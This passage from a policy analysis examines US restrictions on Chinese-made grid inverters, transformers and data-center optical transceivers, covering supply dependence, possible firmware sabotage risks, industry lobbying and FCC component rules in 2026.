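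The order comes closer to the Action Plan's no-adversary standard than the FCC's entry does. A purchase is illegal only if the equipment is foreign-produced, a company tied to a covered country supplied it or a critical part of it, and the Energy Secretary finds an unacceptable risk. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 covered countries, of which China is by far the most important supplier. Equipment from an independent German manufacturer would generally be allowed unless it used critical Chinese components or software.

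The order defines "foreign-produced" as not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. Read literally, this definition exempts a new inverter that runs Chinese firmware but is assembled in Ohio, even though the order lists firmware as a concern.

The ban has no practical effect until the Energy Department makes its findings. The department's rules are due by December 24, 2026. Unlike the FCC's inverter entry, the order also lets the department require owners to isolate or remove equipment they already have. The department asked for comments on installed equipment by October 9, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). Utilities have reason to doubt that much will follow, because Trump issued a similar order in May 2020 that the government never fully carried out. Martin recalls that some investors still responded to that order by making developers liable for the future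 cost of replacing banned equipment.

Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reported that industry groups support the new order's purpose but want restrictions based on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from. Their objection to restricting equipment by origin is strong for a transformer with no electronics, which nobody can switch off from abroad, but weaker for a connected inverter, because the supplier's home government may determine who can send it commands.

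### Dependence and the need for more power

Most of the world's inverters come from China. The White House panel relied on figures from 2020, when companies with US headquarters supplied 7 percent of American inverter shipments, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026). That number is out of date, and it does not give China's share, since the other 93 percent includes European and Japanese companies. US factories have since expanded, and PV Tech's researchers expected them to be able to make 40 gigawatts of inverters a year by the end of 2026. That is still less than the forecast for new utility-scale solar farms alone, and batteries and rooftop systems also need inverters.

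The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and half of the smaller ones used in local distribution, according to Glitchwire's *The White House Just Classified Power Transformers as Essential to National Defense*. A ban on all foreign transformers would therefore severely slow construction, but these figures don't show how much a ban on Chinese ones would hurt, because they cover imports from all countries. Dependence on China is probably greatest for batteries, because Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells.

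The Action Plan also calls for a rapid increase in electricity supply, which the inverter entry hinders by excluding allied suppliers while American production is still short. The European Union chose a narrower measure in 2026, barring EU funding for energy projects that use Chinese inverters. On July 30, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the American entry and threatened countermeasures if it did not, according to a statement Eastmoney republished. If Beijing responded by withholding batteries or transformers, American developers would face the supply disruption that the panel wanted to prevent.

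For now, developers can keep building with models the FCC has already authorized, including Chinese ones. This limits the cost of the entry but also lets the number of Chinese inverters on the grid keep growing. As it did for routers, the FCC allows software updates for these models, but it has not waived its ban on hardware changes. When a chip in an older inverter goes out of production, a foreign manufacturer may be unable to substitute another without a conditional approval. The supply of authorized models will therefore shrink, and American factories will have to grow fast enough to replace them.

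## Parts inside the data center: optical transceivers and chips from August 2026

At the start of August 2026, the FCC's category bans still covered almost none of the equipment in a server hall. Reuters then reported that the agency was drafting a ban on new Chinese models of optical transceivers, which data centers buy in huge numbers.

An optical transceiver is a finger-sized module that plugs into a switch or a server's network card and turns electrical signals into light and back. At the speeds AI clusters need, copper cables work only over a few meters, so operators run fiber over longer distances and put a transceiver at each end.

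Clusters need so many optical transceivers because thousands of chips work together on one problem, repeatedly exchanging results through layers of switches during training. Data going from one server to another might pass through three switches and therefore four links, which require eight transceivers if all four are optical. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, and a typical AI data center has millions, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). In May, TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projected worldwide shipments of more than 92 million in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023.

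### What a compromised module could do

All the traffic on a link passes through the transceiver modules at its ends. The analyst Irina Tsukerman told Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, that modern modules also contain firmware, memory and a management interface. But stealing much data through a module would be difficult. An 800-gigabit model carries up to 100 gigabytes every second and has no room to store it, so it would have to pick out valuable data from the passing traffic and then send it out. The optical-industry research firm Cignal AI (2026) points out that a transceiver has no outside management connection and that the switch controls it. Stolen data would have to leave through the operator's own network, disguised as normal traffic.

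The signal processor is the chip best placed to do this, since it handles the data at full speed. The leading Chinese manufacturers buy theirs from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Large cloud companies often require MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between two network devices. If the switch encrypts the data before passing it to the module, anyone spying through the module gets only scrambled data, but unencrypted links remain exposed.

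An attacker could also use a module to compromise the switch it is plugged into. The switch reads the module's type and temperature from the module's memory, and a flaw in the software that reads them might allow malware onto the switch. Operators can reduce this risk by patching their switches and isolating the management network from the internet.

Sabotage would be simpler, because firmware that turns off the laser on a set date needs no outside connection or readable data, and encryption would not stop it. Chips in a training run wait for one another, so a small share of failed links could stall the whole job. An operator can limit the damage by keeping spares and by using modules from different manufacturers on parallel paths. Testing helps more with these modules than with an inverter that the manufacturer services remotely, because the operator decides when a module's firmware changes.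 But testing could still miss a timer in an approved version.

No one has publicly documented a compromised transceiver from a Chinese supplier. Schuman described the concern as valid but "hypothetical at the moment," and the consultants he interviewed disagreed about how seriously to take it. Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech called the transceiver a "comparatively dumb device" and thought security chiefs should worry more about their software suppliers and stolen credentials. Cignal AI saw "no bona fide security risk." That conclusion is too strong, because its argument addresses data theft and remote control, and a timed shutdown requires neither.

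### What Reuters reported in August

On August 4, Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, Gulf Times, 2026). The measure would not cover servers or storage, despite the broader headline. It was meant to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US data centers. Officials hoped to publish it in 2026, and it would take effect on publication. The sources stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve it.

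Three industry officials separately told Hendel and Desrochers that the administration was considering adding transceivers to its list of security risks (*Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, 2026). Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure from the start of the construction boom.

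The reports did not define "new" or "Chinese." Manufacturers often revise a module to cut its cost or replace a scarce part. Cignal AI expected many such revisions to the current 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit models, and thought the FCC would treat them as new. If so, a ban on "new models" would soon affect the modules data centers were already buying.

It is no easier to decide whether a module is Chinese. The largest Chinese manufacturer, Zhongji Innolight, has production lines in Thailand and uses the brand TeraHop outside China. Cignal AI asked whether a TeraHop module would be Chinese if it were assembled in Malaysia with a processor from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies. It also asked about an Innolight module that Cisco sells under its own name. Both modules would pass a test based on the country of assembly if they were assembled outside China. A test based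 on the manufacturer would block them, but officials would have to find out who made each module.

In a release that I-Connect007 carried, TrendForce also asked whether a switch containing a Chinese optical part could still get FCC authorization. Some newer switches have the optics built in beside the main chip, so an operator cannot simply plug in another supplier's module. A ban that covered those parts would restrict the whole switch.

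### How much of the supply is Chinese

The usual figures for China's share measure different things.

| Measure | Chinese companies' share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers shipped worldwide, 2025 | Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data-communications transceivers, 2025 | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data-communications optical components, first quarter of 2026 | Roughly 60% | Cignal AI |
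| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | About 56% | TrendForce, via I-Connect007 |

*FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) presented the 56 percent as China's global market share, but TrendForce was estimating capacity to make modules, not sales. TrendForce also estimated that Chinese exporters serving North America, including Innolight and Eoptolink, had about 46 percent of world capacity. That figure is more useful for judging an American ban because it leaves out manufacturers that mainly supply China.

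Innolight is the hardest company to replace. Cignal AI estimated its revenue from these components at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 60 percent of it from large US cloud companies. Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, took in $81 million. Coherent, a larger American supplier, has some of its factories in China.

The shortage would be mainly in assembly and testing. Cignal AI said most high-end lasers come from outside China, where manufacturers are already adding capacity, but an unnamed equipment vendor said in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* that most lasers "come through China." Both may be right if Chinese factories assemble modules around imported lasers. In that case, other manufacturers would still have access to the lasers under a ban on finished modules, but could lose it under a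 ban on anything that had passed through China.

### Delays, costs and Chinese retaliation

Innolight's shares fell as much as 16 percent the day after the report, and Eoptolink's also dropped (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*). *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) describes suppliers trying to calm their shareholders.

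Counterpoint Research also expected American cloud companies to suffer. It thought Western suppliers could not replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months, and that new clusters could come online several quarters late. An AI chip without a network connection cannot join a training run, so a shortage of fairly cheap modules could leave far more expensive processors idle. The vendor that spoke to Fierce Network about lasers predicted that a ban would "effectively halt" data-center construction in the United States. It and another vendor estimated that even a rushed American factory would take two or three years, and that moving the whole supply chain would take perhaps five to ten. One of them thought US-made equipment would cost about 25 percent more, while customers expected to pay 5 to 7 percent more.

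Those warnings fit a sudden ban on most Chinese modules better than the one Reuters described. If authorized models remain on sale and minor revisions don't count as new, operators can keep building with them. But even announcing a ban can cause a shortage. Mahapatra advised companies to secure modules for everything they planned to build through 2028, because panic buying would use up the non-Chinese supply before any ban took effect. He warned that a company building a private AI cluster would lose out to Microsoft and Meta in competing for the same scarce modules. Tsukerman said the largest operators can negotiate directly with manufacturers and secure long-term supply, while smaller ones often depend on distributors of cheaper Chinese products.

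The vendors quoted by Fierce Network found the security rationale puzzling, since stealing data through a transceiver is difficult, and suspected that Washington's real aim was to remove a chokepoint. Dependence is the better argument for reducing China's share. Chinese companies dominate production and buyers have no quick substitute, so Beijing could do serious harm by stopping exports. That would also badly hurt Chinese manufacturers. Customers abroad, mainly American cloud companies, provide more than 90 percent of their revenue from the fastest modules, according to Counterpoint Research. Washington could respond by withholding the American signal processors used in the modules.

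The Chinese embassy told Reuters in August that China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that materially harmed its interests. Cignal AI thought Beijing could restrict rare earths and the parts that modules need. TrendForce pointed to wafers of indium phosphide, the semiconductor used in many of the lasers. Such restrictions would hurt American and Japanese manufacturers at a time when the United States needed them to produce more.

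### Lobbying and a possible 3.2-terabit threshold

Microsoft and several other companies met White House officials within weeks of the August report to warn about supply, according to a November 11 Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The market intelligence company Cleanview counted 35 Microsoft data centers under construction in the United States and 134 more planned. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade group, had already written to the FCC on August 13, asking it not to list transceivers. John Miller, the group's policy chief, said chips that cloud companies had already bought could sit unused without modules to connect them.

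The House Select Committee on China wanted the FCC to go ahead. The Pentagon had added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and the committee said such a company should not be "wiring America's data centres." The Pentagon's list is separate from the FCC's Covered List and does not stop Innolight from getting equipment authorizations.

In the same Reuters story, two sources said officials were considering a compromise that would ban only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, four times the speed of an 800-gigabit model. The bank Morgan Stanley had reported the idea in October. Manufacturers do not expect to produce such modules in volume until 2028, and data centers would install most of them from 2029. American suppliers would have about two years to build factories, with less fear of losing the market for the new modules to cheaper Chinese ones.

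The threshold makes sense as a way to reduce dependence. It does little about sabotage in the meantime, because data centers could install millions more Chinese modules at 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits, and the firmware in these slower modules would be no safer than in faster ones. If officials believed that Chinese modules were an urgent danger, they would have little reason to wait for the next generation.

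In September, lawmakers from both parties introduced a narrower bill that would bar the federal government from equipping its sensitive systems with Chinese-made transceivers. It would protect the networks where espionage matters most without restricting what private AI companies can buy.

On November 18, Reuters reported that the administration planned to press ahead with the ban despite objections from Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*, 2026). In early December, there was no sign that the FCC had published the ban.

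### The separate rule on chips inside devices

While it worked on the transceiver ban, the FCC was also tightening its rules on the parts inside other products. Under one restriction that took effect on October 13, 2026, the FCC denies authorization to any device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the Covered List, regardless of the device's brand or where it was made. Logic-bearing components include processors but not simple parts such as resistors.

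According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), a component disqualifies a device only if the component's maker could not get authorization for that kind of device itself. A Huawei processor therefore disqualifies telecommunications equipment. A Hikvision processor disqualifies certain surveillance cameras, but not necessarily an unrelated product.

In the second half of October, the FCC stopped the sale of two products containing parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. The law firm noted that there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the rule. A manufacturer has to work out whether an unfamiliar chip supplier belongs to a listed company, and a supplier several steps down the chain may not disclose this.

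Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외*, a Korean news report that cited the South China Morning Post, wrote in September that the final rules did not include transceivers. Trade press reports, including *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), described this as transceivers avoiding restrictions. But the FCC can still ban them without reopening the component rules, by adding them to the Covered List once it has a national security determination. The November reports show that officials were still working on this.

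The table compares three modules. The first column of results is for the rules in force in mid-November, and the others are for two forms the transceiver ban could take.

| Module | Rules in mid-November 2026 | With a ban on all new Chinese models | With a ban only at 3.2 terabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight 800-gigabit model, already authorized | Allowed | Allowed, but a revised version might not be | Allowed |
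| New Innolight 3.2-terabit model with an American signal processor | Allowed, once authorized | Banned | Banned |
| New US-branded 800-gigabit model with a HiSilicon signal processor | Banned, if the FCC treats it as telecommunications equipment | Same | Same |

The American company can comply with the October rule by replacing the suspect chip with a Broadcom or Marvell processor. Innolight, the manufacturer the administration says it is worried about, already uses American processors. It has nothing to change, even though its own engineers write the firmware that controls the laser, because the rule applies to hardware and Innolight is not on the Covered List.

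The FCC could learn more from another of its July proposals, which might require manufacturers to disclose the hardware and software in each device. A software list could show who wrote a module's firmware, which a buyer cannot tell from the brand or the processor. It would not show whether the firmware was safe, and the FCC would need a way to verify the list.

### Stricter rules or more targeted ones

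The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the FCC to examine the parts inside devices. Its case is strongest when a listed company's processor controls a product sold under a trusted name, because a buyer who doesn't know what is inside the product cannot decide whether to isolate or replace it.

Industry groups accept the aim but object to the breadth of the rules. In September, CCIA asked for more targeted rules, warning that the proposals could disrupt trusted supply chains without a matching gain in security. INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and network companies, argued that delays and duplicate authorization steps would slow construction, and that ambiguous rules could exclude trusted products. The complaint about ambiguity has some merit because the list of companies is missing. The FCC could resolve much of the ambiguity by publishing the names of listed companies'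 subsidiaries, which would also make the component rule harder to evade.

The industry's criticism of disclosure is less convincing. Compiling a list of parts costs money, but it doesn't ban any of them, and officials and buyers need the list to limit restrictions to the parts that matter.

Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that the government should require testing and quality controls instead of a blanket ban. For transceivers, this could include encryption on sensitive links, firmware that only the operator can update, and enough suppliers to withstand the loss of one. These measures would also apply to the modules that a ban on new models leaves in place. They would not end China's hold on manufacturing, because that would require new factories elsewhere.

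A policy that put security first might not start with transceivers. Tsukerman expected later restrictions on network switches, storage controllers and baseboard management controllers, the small computers that let administrators restart or reprogram a server remotely. Someone who controlled these parts could do much more than someone who controlled a transceiver, including reading data before the switch encrypts it, replacing a server's software or shutting the server down.
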